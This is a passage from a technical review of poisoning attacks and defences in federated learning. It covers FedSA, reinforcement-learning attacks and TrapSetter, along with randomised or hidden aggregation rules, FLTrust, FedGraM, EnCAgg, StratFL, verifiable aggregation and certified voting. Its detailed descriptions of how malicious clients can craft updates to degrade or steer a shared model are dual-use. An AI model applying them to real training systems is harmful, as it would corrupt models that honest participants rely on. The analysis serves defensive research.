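where ε is the honest share of clients and δ bounds the distance between the simulated data and any honest client's data. L, L_v and L_z describe how sharply the loss, the attacker's expected future reward and the gradient can change, and η is the learning rate. If the simulated data is exactly right, δ is zero and the attacker loses nothing. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and a server that averages all clients' updates, and the simulator averages them too. No term covers a simulator with the wrong rule.

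Simulating the wrong aggregation rule could hurt the attack much more than using slightly wrong data. If the simulator averages, larger updates do more damage, so the policy will learn to send large ones, and a real server running Krum will reject them. The opposite mistake should be less serious, because a policy trained against Krum would send smaller updates, which plain averaging would accept but dilute. The method wouldn't detect either mistake because it never compares the simulator's predictions with the models the server returns.

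*Learning to Attack Distributionally Robust Federated Learning* (Shen, Li and Zheng, 2020), an earlier workshop paper from the same group, comes closest to testing this. It includes a version of the attack that isn't given the server's aggregation rule and always simulates plain averaging. On MNIST with ten clients, one of them malicious, this version caused more errors than two simpler attacks, even when the server used the median or Krum.

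That is encouraging for an attacker, but the experiment limits how much a wrong rule can hurt the attack. The policy chooses only a single number, between roughly −1 and 1, that multiplies the attacker's gradient. It can't learn to send an enormous update, the mistake one would expect from simulating an average. The runs also lasted only 30 rounds, and the models used a special form of training meant to withstand shifts in the data. Whether a policy with more freedom would still work with a wrong rule is unknown.

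### Steering towards a chosen accuracy

The FedSA attack, which Pan and colleagues compared with FMPA, also aims for a chosen accuracy. It borrows from sliding mode control, a method for steering a system whose behavior is only roughly known. The designer chooses a relation that the error should satisfy, and the controller pushes the system back whenever it deviates from that relation in either direction.

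The attacker starts with a reference model w* of roughly the desired accuracy, which it can get by stopping training early. The error is e = w* − w, where w is the global model, and the attacker wants it to change at the rate

de/dt = −k·e − C

With C = 0, the error shrinks exponentially to zero at a rate set by k. At k = 0.5 per round, less than 1% of the error remains after ten rounds. With a nonzero C, the global model settles at w* + C/k, so the attacker can change the goal without training a new reference model. Pan and colleagues give no formula linking C to accuracy, so the attacker presumably must find a suitable value by testing models on its own data.

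The malicious models then change at the rate

u = J⁻¹·[k·e + η·sign(s) − Θ + C]

Here s measures how far the system is from the chosen relation, and η sets the strength of the correction. J is again the derivative of the aggregation rule, and Θ is the effect of the other clients on the global model. An attacker who doesn't know the rule has neither J nor Θ.

FedSA estimates J from the returned models:

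J ≈ (change in the global model) / (change in the malicious model)

This estimate attributes the whole change to the attacker. Suppose a server averages 50 clients, five of them malicious, so the true J for the five together is 0.1. From one round to the next, the malicious clients raise a parameter by 0.02, which adds 0.002 to the average, while the honest clients lower the average by 0.003. The global model falls by 0.001, so the estimate of J is −0.05, which has the wrong sign. If the malicious clients had raised the parameter by 0.2, the estimate would have been 0.085, much closer to the true value, but a larger change is easier to detect.

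Pan and colleagues prove that the error converges as planned if J is continuous. The formula also requires J to have an inverse. Neither condition holds for Krum or the median. The proof also uses the exact J and Θ. The supplement gives a simpler formula that drops Θ and uses a very large η to overpower the other clients, but it still needs J.

The experiments went far better than the theory suggested. The table gives final accuracy as a percentage, with 50 clients, 10% of them malicious.

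| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, target 60 | CIFAR-10, target 50 | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, target 90 | MNIST, target 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.6 | 59.8 | 50.9 | 98.0 | 90.5 | 80.7 |
| Median | 64.2 | 57.2 | 51.0 | 97.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 66.3 | 62.2 | 50.7 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 66.9 | 60.6 | 50.5 | 98.0 | 89.4 | 80.0 |
| Bulyan | 66.1 | 61.9 | 49.8 | 97.9 | 88.2 | 77.8 |
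| FLTrust | 66.7 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 98.0 | 89.2 | 77.5 |
| Centered Clipping | 66.8 | 62.1 | 50.4 | 98.0 | 93.8 | 76.9 |

Most results are within about 3 percentage points of the target accuracy. The largest miss is with median aggregation, and Pan and colleagues attribute it to the small number of malicious clients. FedSA also comes close when the target is 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, so it can serve as an ordinary untargeted attack.

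It isn't clear why the attack works so well. An early-stopped model lies near the path of honest training, so malicious models that pull towards it may not look unusual. That could explain the results for the mild targets but not for the 10% ones. It would help to know how accurate the estimates of J were and how often each rule accepted the malicious models.

An attacker using FedSA must observe the global model in successive rounds, keep a record of its own malicious models, and have enough data to choose a reference model. The tests mostly met the first requirement because the server selected at least half of the clients in every round. In a cross-device system, that requirement would be as hard to meet as it is for XFED.

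### Information, rounds and changes of rule

The methods use the returned model for different purposes, and only blind covert model poisoning and FedSA use it in place of the rule.

| Method | Aggregation rule | Use of the returned model | Rounds in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert model poisoning, known rule | known | starting point for the next search | 30 to 70 |
| Covert model poisoning, blind | unknown | tests whether the last attack got through | 300 |
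| Reinforcement learning | known | reveals honest clients' data and the current state | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2020 version | assumed to be averaging | reveals honest clients' data and the current state | 30 |
| FedSA | unknown | measures the error and estimates the rule's derivative | 20 to 100 |

The round counts come from different models and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods by speed. FedSA's short runs reflect Pan and colleagues' training setup, which makes several passes over the local data per round.

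All these experiments keep the same rule throughout a run. If the server changed it, the blind algorithm would need time to adapt. For example, if λ is 1.2 and the new rule accepts only steps a quarter as long as before, the attacker would need eight reductions to reach an acceptable step, and the server would reject the attack in most of those rounds. FedSA's next estimate of J would compare outputs from the old and new rules, but later estimates would involve only the new one. The change would affect the reinforcement learning attack most, because its policy would still suit the old rule. The attacker would have to identify the new rule and retrain the policy, which took up to 400 rounds in the original set-up.

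If the server switches rules at random, the feedback is even less useful, because what the attacker learns about one round's rule may not apply to the next. To defend against their attack, Li, Sun and Zheng suggest changing the aggregation rule or the share of clients the server selects.

The server can also learn from experience. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, train a defence policy in simulation against several attacks, including the reinforcement learning attack, then adjust it during the first 50 real rounds on MNIST or the first 100 on CIFAR-10. The policy controls the defence's settings, so the function the attacker is trying to learn changes in response to the attack. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2024) similarly uses a learned policy to adjust the clients' weights in every round.

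## Hiding and randomising the rule as a defence

A server can keep its aggregation rule secret and switch between rules at random to hinder both rule-specific attacks and attacks that learn from feedback. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studies how much this helps. The benefit depends on how poorly an attack built for one rule performs against the others, and on how well a rule-agnostic attack performs against all of them.

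### A secret rule that stays the same

Zhao, Xie and colleagues start with a set of M candidate rules and measure damage with a coefficient α. Let V̄ be the mean of the honest updates and Q the aggregate that the server computes under attack. A rule is (h, α)-robust if, with h malicious clients,

Q · V̄ > 0

‖Q − V̄‖² ≤ α · (average squared distance of the honest updates from V̄)

The first condition keeps the aggregate pointing roughly in the honest direction. The second limits how far the aggregate can be from the honest mean, relative to how much honest updates vary. A smaller α is better for the server.

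Let αᵢⱼ be the coefficient of rule j under attack i. These values form an impact matrix with a row for each attack and a column for each rule. The largest value in column j is αⱼⱼ, because attack j is defined as the one that does the most damage to rule j.

If the server announces rule j, the attacker chooses attack j and does damage αⱼⱼ. If the rule is secret, the attacker has to guess and can do at most αⱼⱼ, but can also try each attack for a while, watch the global model and keep whichever does the most damage. With four candidate rules and 20 rounds per trial, this would take 80 rounds. Because secrecy then only delays the attack, Zhao, Xie and colleagues recommend changing the rule during training.

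The attacker may not need many trials, because plain averaging would be a good first guess. *Fake or Compromised?* describes it as the only rule in practical use.

### Drawing a new rule each round

In the dynamic version, the server draws one of M rules at random in every round, choosing rule j with probability pⱼ. Uniform sampling sets every pⱼ to 1/M. For weighted sampling, the server first computes a trusted update from a small dataset of its own. It then runs all M rules on the clients' updates and sets each pⱼ in proportion to the similarity between rule j's result and the trusted update.

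Random switching predates this study. *MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) also draws a rule uniformly in each round, but it allows the attacker to know the whole pool of rules and keeps only the draw secret. Hiding the pool and hiding the draw are worth considering separately because they contribute very different amounts to the defence.

In a made-up example, a server has two rules, A and B. An attack built for one rule has an impact of 10 on that rule and 2 on the other. A rule-agnostic attack has an impact of 7 on both.

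| Server | Attack built for A | Attack built for B | Rule-agnostic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses A, publicly | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Draws A or B with equal probability | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Random switching reduces the worst impact from 10 to 6 if the attacker can use only the specialised attacks. The rule-agnostic attack raises it to 7, so switching reduces the impact by 3 instead of 4, and the attacker no longer has any reason to specialise.

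Adding more rules doesn't solve this problem. With four rules of the same kind, a specialised attack would have an average impact of (10 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 4, but the rule-agnostic attack would still have an impact of 7. A rule-agnostic attack is plausible because robust rules share weaknesses. McGaughey and colleagues observe that trimming, medians and variants of Krum all tolerate larger deviations in directions where honest updates naturally vary.

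Even an attack specialised for one rule may work well against others. In the earlier one-parameter example, a malicious value of 5 produces the highest possible aggregate under both Krum and the median, so switching between those two rules would not reduce the damage from an attacker who could see the honest values.

### From a maximum to an expectation

An attacker who knows the pool and its probabilities can calculate the average impact of each attack and choose the best one:

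maxᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ·αᵢⱼ

If the attacker doesn't know the pool and picks attack i with probability aᵢ, the expected impact is

Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ·αᵢⱼ ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ·αᵢⱼ

Zhao, Xie and colleagues write that a black-box server lowers the worst case from a maximum to an expectation. The expectation can't be larger than the maximum because an average can't exceed its largest term.

In the illustration, an attacker who knows the pool chooses the rule-agnostic attack and gets 7, while one who picks among the three attacks at random gets (6 + 6 + 7)/3 ≈ 6.33. The server's random draw therefore accounts for a reduction of 3, and the secrecy of the pool for only 0.67, even if the attacker chooses blindly. An attacker who suspected that the server was switching rules could use the rule-agnostic attack and get 7, so that expected value is easier to reach than "worst case" suggests.

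Real impact matrices can be much less balanced. In the mismatch experiments of Fang and colleagues, the Krum attack added 56 points of error under Krum and 3 under trimmed mean, while the trimmed mean attack added 0 under Krum and 13 under trimmed mean. If impacts averaged across rounds, the Krum attack would add 29.5 points against a server that switched evenly between the two rules. Neither attack would add more than 13 against a server that always used trimmed mean and disclosed it. The best mixture would use Krum in about 15% of rounds and limit the added error to 11 points, only 2 less than with trimmed mean alone.

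A weak rule in the pool can also harm ordinary training. In *FedStrategist* (2025), where a learned agent picks the rule, Krum failed completely in a test with very uneven client data and 5 malicious clients out of 20. A server that randomly picked Krum in a quarter of its rounds would take on some of that risk.

### What the theorems guarantee

The robustness theorem covers an attack that breaks some of the rules in the pool, in the sense that their aggregates no longer point in the honest direction. Let a be the largest value of |Q · V̄| among the broken rules and b the smallest value of Q · V̄ among the others. The aggregate still points in the honest direction on average if

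(total probability of the unbroken rules) > a/(a + b)

If the broken rules push the model backwards by up to 2 and the others push it forwards by at least 1, the unbroken rules need more than two-thirds of the probability to guarantee that the model moves forwards on average. A server that draws uniformly from four rules can therefore tolerate one broken rule, but not two. The theorem also gives the server's expected coefficient, ᾱ = Σⱼ pⱼ·αⱼ. Both results are averages over the draw, so the model can still move backwards in any round when the server draws a broken rule.

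With equal probabilities and q broken rules, the condition becomes M/q > 1 + a/b. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues had already proved nearly the same condition, with an upper bound in place of a. Their proof covers an attacker who knows the pool, so the guarantee comes from randomness and doesn't require keeping the pool secret.

The convergence theorem concerns the average size of the gradient over T rounds, with K clients per round. It makes these assumptions:

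- Each honest client's gradient estimates are correct on average, with variance at most G_l².
- The squared distance between an honest client's true gradient and the gradient of the overall loss F is at most G_g².
- F is L-smooth, which limits how abruptly its gradient can change.
- Fewer than half of the clients in any round are malicious.
- The clients use momentum (a running average of past gradients), and the server sets the momentum and learning rate to prescribed values.

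Under these assumptions,

(1/T) · Σₜ E‖∇F(w(t−1))‖² ≤ C₁/T + C₂/√T + 15·ᾱ·G_g²

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the starting model, the noise and the smoothness of F, and C₂ also depends on ᾱ. The first two terms shrink as training continues. The last one doesn't, so the guarantee is only that training gets close to a point where the gradient is zero. How close depends on how much client data differs and on the average coefficient of the rules. If every client's data has the same distribution, G_g is zero and the last term disappears.

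The theorem supports random switching less than it appears to. If αⱼ is rule j's worst coefficient over all attacks, then ᾱ in the illustration is the average of 10 and 10, which is no better than a single public rule. The average falls to 6 only if the coefficients are those for one particular attack, and only if no attack is the worst for both rules.

### Experiments with a black-box server

Zhao, Xie and colleagues tested the idea on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, of which 2.5% to 10% were malicious. The server sampled 20% of the clients per round, so a round had on average one to four malicious clients among the 40 sampled. The pool of aggregation rules contained the median, trimmed mean, Bulyan and a version of Krum that averages ten updates. For CIFAR-10, they drew each client's mix of data from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5.

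The paper measures impact as the drop in accuracy relative to plain averaging without an attack, and counts any improvement as zero. Its impact values therefore include any accuracy lost to the robust rule itself, which the usual definition of attack impact leaves out. The paper plots these values and gives only their order in the text.

The rule-specific attacks were the Fang attack and the tailored attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, each with versions for the different rules. The attacker used the matching version against a single public rule and the version with the highest overall impact against a public pool. The black-box server with uniform sampling did better than both kinds of public server on both datasets, and weighted sampling did better still. The advantage persisted with 500 and 1,000 clients, and on CIFAR-10 with Dirichlet parameters of 0.2 and 1.0.

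The server with a public pool and the server with a hidden pool do exactly the same thing when both sample uniformly from the same four rules, so only the attacker's choice of attack can differ. The gap between their results therefore measures how poorly an uninformed attacker chooses, but the paper doesn't describe how that attacker chooses. The further gain from weighted sampling comes from the server's trusted data, which would help just as much if the server published its rules.

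The rule-agnostic attacks were Gaussian noise, label flipping and A Little Is Enough. Fixed and randomly drawn rules both defended well against them. As the share of malicious clients rose, the attacks' impact stayed about the same with either defence, while the undefended model got worse. Plain averaging did fairly well against label flipping on FEMNIST, however, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues attribute to client sampling. Random switching had no clear advantage because the fixed rules already worked well.

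The evidence is weakest here because the three attacks tested are fairly mild, and the value of secrecy depends on how well the best rule-agnostic attack performs. The tests did not include Min-Max or Min-Sum, which had been available since 2021. The tests also predate some stronger attacks.

The earlier CIFAR-10 results of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give a rough idea of how much hiding the rule helps when an attacker can use those two attacks. An attacker who used the better of the two instead of an attack built for the rule lost about 25 points of impact against AFA and 13 against Krum, but only about 6 or less against the other four rules. Hiding the rule would therefore have helped a lot with AFA and Krum, but little or not at all with the others.

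### When the attacker knows the pool

The MixTailor experiments draw the aggregation rule at random from a pool that is not secret. The pool contains 64 rules, made up of 16 variants each of Krum, the median, the geometric median and Bulyan that measure distance differently. Two of the 12 clients are malicious and send the mean of the honest updates with its sign reversed, multiplied by ε. A small ε defeats Krum, while a large ε defeats the median.

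On MNIST with IID data, MixTailor came within 1 percentage point of the accuracy of a server that averaged only the honest updates, at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. It always did better than the worst rule in its pool and worse than the best, as one would expect from an average. Removing the Bulyan variants from the pool raised accuracy by about 2 points.

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker, who tests four values of ε in each round and uses the most damaging one. Against MixTailor, the attacker tests the values on one rule picked at random from the pool.

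| Server | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Averages only the honest updates | 97.6–97.7% |
| MixTailor | 91.8–92.6% |
| Median | 85–87% |
| Krum | 83–85% |

Random drawing helped here but still left the model about 5 points below the ideal. A stronger attacker than the one tested would choose the ε with the worst average effect over the whole pool. This would take 4 × 64 = 256 evaluations per round, or about 1.3 seconds at the average running time of 5 milliseconds that Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues report. They chose the simpler attacker so that it would need about as much computation as the attacks on single rules.

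They do describe a stronger attack in theory. It looks for malicious updates B that solve

minimise ξ

subject to AGRⱼ(B, honest updates) · V̄ ≤ ξ for every rule j in the pool

If the solution has ξ below zero, the same updates push the model backwards whichever rule the server draws. Such updates may not exist, and finding them is computationally hard in general. If the attacker again fixes the direction, only a scaling factor remains to be found, but a solution still may not exist.

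MixTailor also assumes that no single round can do much damage. This assumption would fail if the pool of rules included plain averaging, because an enormous update could ruin the model the first time the server drew that rule.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the updates

A server can also look at the updates before deciding which rule to use. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, propose a hybrid defence that runs every rule in its set and adopts the result with the lowest loss on about 100 examples held by the server:

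choose the rule j that minimises L(w(t−1) + AGRⱼ(g₁, …, gₙ))

A second version needs no such data. It passes the results of all the rules through FreqFed, which keeps the largest cluster and averages the results in it.

Neither version relies on secrecy. In the illustration, a server that always picked the better rule would suffer only 2 from either specialised attack, even if the attacker knew everything about the defence. It would still suffer 7 from the rule-agnostic attack, which neither rule stops.

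Yue and colleagues tested the defence with 30 clients and non-IID data on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and phone sensor readings. No single rule was best against every attack. The hybrid versions weren't always best either, but they avoided the complete failures that other defences had under at least one attack. With the hybrids, the attacks' average impact on the two image datasets stayed below 10 points even when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. The hybrids also remained effective when the attackers changed tactics between rounds or split into two groups using different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the version with server data took 1.33 seconds to run, compared with 0.30 seconds for Krum alone.

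Yue and colleagues then built an attack, TrapSetter, to beat their own defence. The attacker predicts the next global model and searches nearby for the model with the lowest accuracy. The search covers two directions, one opposed to honest training and one random. The malicious clients then send updates that would make plain averaging produce that model, each scaled by its own random factor. The attacker does not need to know which rule the server will pick. Against the version of the defence with server data, TrapSetter's impact was 5 to 15 points higher than that of other attacks when at least 30% of clients were malicious. This fits the illustration, in which a flexible server stops specialised attacks more easily than general ones.

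### Whether clients should know the rule

Keeping the aggregation rule secret takes the server almost no extra work, and it forces an attacker to experiment or settle for a general attack. But malicious clients are among the participants, so the server can hide the rule from them only by hiding it from every client.

Honest clients have good reason to want to know the aggregation rule, because it determines whose data counts. Under Krum, a hospital with unusual patients could take part for hundreds of rounds without the server ever selecting its update. If the rule is secret, the hospital can't tell whether this is likely, and it has no basis for objecting. The case for disclosure is strongest in the cross-silo setting, where the clients are organisations that can negotiate terms. Secrecy is also harder to maintain there, since a leak from any one of them would expose the rule.

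A client that knows the rule can't fully check that the server followed it. *PoCQ* (2026), a defence for federated learning without a central server, points out that the usual robust rules require one party to have access to all the updates in a round. A client sees only its own update and the resulting global model. It could catch some violations, such as a change to the global model longer than τ when the server claims to use norm bounding, but it couldn't confirm that the server had run Krum honestly. A full check would require the other clients' updates, which are private and would also help an attacker.

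Publishing the pool and its probabilities while hiding each draw seems a reasonable compromise. It resembles cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret. In the illustration, publishing the pool raises the attack's impact by at most 0.67. If the draws are independent, the server could also announce each one after the round without helping the attacker predict the next. It could commit to its random numbers before training to show that it hadn't picked the draws to suit itself. None of these experiments tests such a scheme.

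Secure aggregation is a privacy measure that lets the server learn the combined update without seeing any individual one. It makes this defence harder to use because the rules in these pools need the individual updates. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues leave how to run MixTailor efficiently under secure aggregation as an open problem.

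## Defences that use trusted data, client history or verification

A server that doesn't rely on secrecy needs information that the attacker can't control. It can collect some clean data, find out which clients are honest, or record how each client behaves over time. Cryptographic proofs can guarantee that the server followed its rule, and certified predictions can guarantee that a few malicious clients can't change a particular prediction. These defences should work even if the attacker knows them, so the most important tests use an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence.

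### Why a trusted reference helps

Krum and the median compare clients' updates with one another, so malicious clients help determine what looks normal. Cao and colleagues see this as the basic weakness of such rules, because any client could be malicious from the server's perspective. In their defence, FLTrust, the server computes a reference update g₀ from its own clean data. Min-Max and similar attacks rely on the server accepting any update within the spread of honest ones, but FLTrust weights each update by its direction relative to g₀, regardless of its distance from the other updates.

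Suppose g₀ is (1, 0) in the two worked examples for Min-Max. When the honest updates were widely spread, the malicious update was (−2.46, 0). It points directly away from g₀, so FLTrust gives it no weight. When the honest updates were close together, the malicious update was (0.67, 0). FLTrust stretches it to (1, 0), which makes it harmless.

FLTrust is weaker against updates that deviate perpendicular to the server's update g₀. With a shift of one standard deviation, A Little Is Enough sends an update about as far from the honest mean as a typical honest one. If both deviations are roughly perpendicular to g₀, the two updates get similar trust scores. The honest deviations mostly cancel out in the average, but the malicious ones add up because they are identical.

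### The evidence on FLTrust

In Cao and colleagues' own tests, a neural network trained on MNIST with FLTrust had an error rate of 4%, even when 60% of clients were malicious and used a version of the Fang attack built for FLTrust. Plain averaging had the same error rate with no attack. The server needed fewer than 100 clean examples, provided that they weren't too different from the clients' data overall.

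Later results for FLTrust are mixed. It was the best defence against XFED, but PoisonedFL and the pill attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about the level of random guessing. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *EnCAgg*, FLTrust's accuracy was 81% without an attack. The A Little Is Enough attack reduced this to 56% with 10% malicious clients and to 20% with 60%. In the same tests on MNIST, accuracy stayed at about 90% or higher, so MNIST results may overstate FLTrust's robustness.

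The most direct evidence against FLTrust comes from *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compares it with the paper's own defence. The cross-device system had 500 clients and sampled 10% of them per round. The cross-silo system had 50 clients, all participating in every round, and used a larger model. The table gives the highest percentage accuracy reached during training on CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data.

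| Attack | Cross-device, averaging | Cross-device, FLTrust | Cross-device, FedGraM | Cross-silo, averaging | Cross-silo, FLTrust | Cross-silo, FedGraM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 71.3 | 34.7 | 71.7 | – | – | – |
| A Little Is Enough | 66.7 | 39.4 | 72.5 | 79.2 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| Fang, for trimmed mean | 38.7 | 37.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 | 74.9 | 78.6 |
| Min-Max | 48.6 | 19.1 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
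| Min-Sum | 18.0 | 36.9 | 71.3 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 76.3 |

In the cross-device system, FLTrust stayed below 40% even under label flipping, which did little harm to plain averaging, so the rule itself was probably holding back training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the server's model is a poor reference because it trains in every round, while each client trains only occasionally. However, the server and clients in FLTrust all start each round from the current global model, and this explanation seems to require a server that keeps a separate model. Another possible explanation is that the reference was noisy because it was computed from too little data.

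In the cross-silo system, FLTrust failed only under Min-Sum, which also did far more damage than Min-Max to plain averaging. This is odd because Min-Sum usually has the tighter distance limit. Wu and colleagues may have tested a different attack, since the formulas they print for both attacks differ from the original ones.

### Whether the server should hold data

One objection to FLTrust is that it trains on data held by the server, whereas federated learning is meant to keep data away from the server. *StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) calls this server-side training "an unreasonable assumption in most FL deployments". The server in *StratFL* also holds 1,000 clean examples, but it uses them only to measure loss.

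The origin of the data seems to matter more than the amount. A company can photograph 100 street signs without using any client's data, but 100 medical scans must come from patients. Wu and colleagues suggest that a data owner could act as the server, or that all clients could contribute to a shared public dataset. The second option would let malicious clients contribute too.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) also allows a trusted client to take over the server's role temporarily. The method requires only the server and one other client to be honest, and it works without knowing how many clients are malicious. The paper proves a bound on how far the result can be from the optimum. This arrangement would suit a group of hospitals better than a network of anonymous phones.

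### FedGraM: testing how a model separates classes

FedGraM needs only one clean example per class. The server runs each client's model on these examples and records the embeddings, the internal representations that the model's final layers use to classify the examples. It scales each embedding to length 1 and computes the cosine between every pair to form a table called a Gram matrix. A good model produces dissimilar embeddings for different classes, so most cosines should be small. The server computes the matrix's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), removes the 30% of models with the largest norms and averages the rest.

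With ten classes, the norm is √10 ≈ 3.2 if all embeddings are perpendicular to one another and 10 if they are all identical. Wu and colleagues found that, early in training, the norm on 10 images indicated a model's quality better than accuracy on 100 images.

FedGraM tests how a model behaves, so it does not assume that an update is safe because it is close to honest ones. It does assume that malicious clients make up no more than 30% of the clients in a round and that the server has an example of every class. When some classes were missing, it failed against the Min-Sum attack on all three datasets tested.

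In the adaptive attack, malicious clients train their models to spread all embeddings as far apart as possible, without trying to classify anything correctly. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22% when data was distributed nearly evenly across clients. Accuracy was 72% if the server combined the remaining models with trimmed mean instead of averaging them. The malicious models were easy to trim because they were very different from the honest ones. A stronger attacker would also keep its models within a distance limit, but Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

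FedGraM also does not examine the final decision layers. On a model without batch normalisation, FedPerturb changes only the biases of the last layer, which would leave the Gram matrix unchanged.

### EnCAgg: clustering around known honest clients

EnCAgg needs no clean data, but the server must know at least two clients that are certainly honest. Each round works as follows:

1. Project all the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
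2. Measure the distances between the known honest updates and use a fairly small one as the clustering radius.
3. Group nearby updates with DBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need to be told the number of clusters. Find the cluster that contains the known honest clients, or the nearest one, and drop any member that is more than three radii from all of them.
4. Use a small neural network to generate artificial points around the edge of that cluster, then cluster again so that isolated honest updates can join. Average the real updates in the final cluster.

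EnCAgg does not assume that the largest group of updates is honest or that the number of malicious updates stays the same, two assumptions that attackers can exploit. In the experiments, each malicious client could choose whether to attack in each round. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, EnCAgg's accuracy was 81.6% without an attack and at least 80.4% under three attacks, even when 60% of clients were malicious. Most of the method's complexity may be unnecessary, since removing the generator of artificial points reduced performance by only about 0.1 points in a news recommendation test.

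An attacker who knows the defence can hide changes in the directions that the projection discards, but the size of these changes is limited because the projection keeps the directions with the most variation. If a share f of the clients all add the same shift of length D, they create a variance of about f(1 − f)·D² in the direction of the shift. For the projection to discard that direction, this variance must stay below V, the variance in the second of the two directions kept. With 10% malicious clients, D can be at most about 3.3·√V, which moves the plain average by 0.33·√V. With 60%, the average can move by about 1.2·√V.

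Under an adaptive attack of this kind, with access to the honest updates, EnCAgg reached 97.5% accuracy with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%. Accuracy that high suggests the dataset was MNIST. The attack was fairly weak, since plain averaging still reached 95.5% with 10% malicious clients. A harder test would hide the same small shift in every round, because PoisonedFL's success suggests that such shifts can accumulate.

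An attacker can exploit the list of honest clients by compromising one of them, which makes the server cluster updates around a malicious reference.

### StratFL: a game between server and attacker

Attackers can evade defences that rely on clients' past behaviour. PoisonedFL passed FLDetector's consistency check, and a slightly modified version evaded a detector that counted sign flips. StratFL instead records whether each client's model lowers the loss on the server's data. It is meant to counter attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to keep the server's trust. Twarakavi and Nadendla call this behaviour covert model poisoning, a name Wei and colleagues use for a different attack.

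In their model, every malicious client sends

g′ = (1 − 2a)·g

where g is its honest gradient and a is between 0 and 1. The client is honest at a = 0, sends nothing useful at a = 0.5 and fully reverses its gradient at a = 1. The server gives client k a weight sₖ and tries to minimise its expected loss. The attacker tries to

maximise (expected loss) − λ·Σ(1 − sₖ), summed over the malicious clients

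where the second term is the cost of losing the server's trust. Neither side sees the other's choice, so each estimates it from the losses it can measure. The server's suspicion of client k is the average, over the last five rounds, of

σ(ℓₖ − 0.99·ℓ)

where ℓₖ is the loss of the client's model, ℓ is the loss of the previous global model and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (Twarakavi and Nadendla print the difference the other way round, which would make the most helpful clients look the most suspicious.) The attacker estimates its clients' weights by comparing the loss of their models with that of the returned global model. In each round, both sides then take a small gradient step towards their own goal.

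This suspicion score isn't very sensitive. If the previous loss was 0.5, a client that lowers it to 0.4 scores 0.48 and one that raises it to 0.7 scores 0.55.

The experiments used 10 clients and 50 rounds. On MNIST, StratFL kept accuracy above 99% with up to 70% malicious clients, whereas the median and trimmed mean fell to 10% accuracy when half the clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, every method lost accuracy as the share of malicious clients grew, but StratFL lost the least for shares up to 50%.

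The attack was mild, however. With up to 40% malicious clients, every method, including plain averaging, reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST. The attacker could only shrink or reverse honest gradients, so these results don't show how the methods perform against attackers who can choose the direction of their updates. StratFL is supposed to prevent an attacker from regaining trust by behaving well for a while, but five honest rounds clear a client's record of suspicion. The experiments hardly test this, because the server's weights settled within ten rounds and the attack then stayed constant.

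### Proving that the server followed its rule

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, give clients a way to check the server's work, using one simple rule:

1. Each client scales its update to a fixed length. It publishes commitments, cryptographic values that fix the scaled update and its original length without revealing them, and sends the actual values to the server.
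2. The server checks the scaling, adds up the scaled updates and measures the cosine similarity between each one and the total.
3. It removes the updates below a public threshold and averages the rest at their original lengths.
4. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it.

Lesaignoux and colleagues prove that the server has a negligible chance of getting a false result accepted or of secretly adding, replacing or leaving out an update. The public record doesn't reveal the updates, or which clients the server excluded. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, a permanent public record and a limit of one submission per client per round. It also requires clients to prove that they scaled their updates correctly, unless the server is trusted not to collude with them on this.

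Proving that the server computed the aggregate correctly removes the need to trust the server, but it doesn't restrict malicious clients. The similarity threshold is public, so an attacker can simulate the rule. Suppose ten clients send updates in the same direction, nine of length 1 and a malicious one of length 100. All ten pass the similarity test, the average has length 10.9, and the proof correctly confirms that result. A tight public limit on length would prevent this attack, but a correctly computed rule can still be vulnerable to others.

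Robustness therefore has to be tested experimentally. With 10% to 40% malicious clients, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points under this rule across six attacks and three datasets, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. None of the attacks targeted this rule specifically. At the sizes tested, generating and checking the proofs took minutes and required hundreds of megabytes of storage. Most of this overhead grows with the number of parameters times the number of clients, so the method is more practical for a few organisations than for many phones.

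### Certified predictions

A certified defence guarantees a result against every possible attack, whatever the attacker knows, as long as the number of malicious clients stays within a bound. *FLCert* (2022) gets its guarantee by training a separate model for each group of clients and taking a majority vote among the models. In one version the groups don't overlap, so each malicious client can corrupt only one model.

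The bound follows from counting votes. Suppose ten models vote 9 to 1 for a label. If three of the nine switch, the label still wins 6 to 4, but a fourth switch would make it a tie. The prediction is therefore safe from up to three malicious clients. Even a unanimous vote is safe from only four, so ten groups give no guarantee against five malicious clients in different groups.

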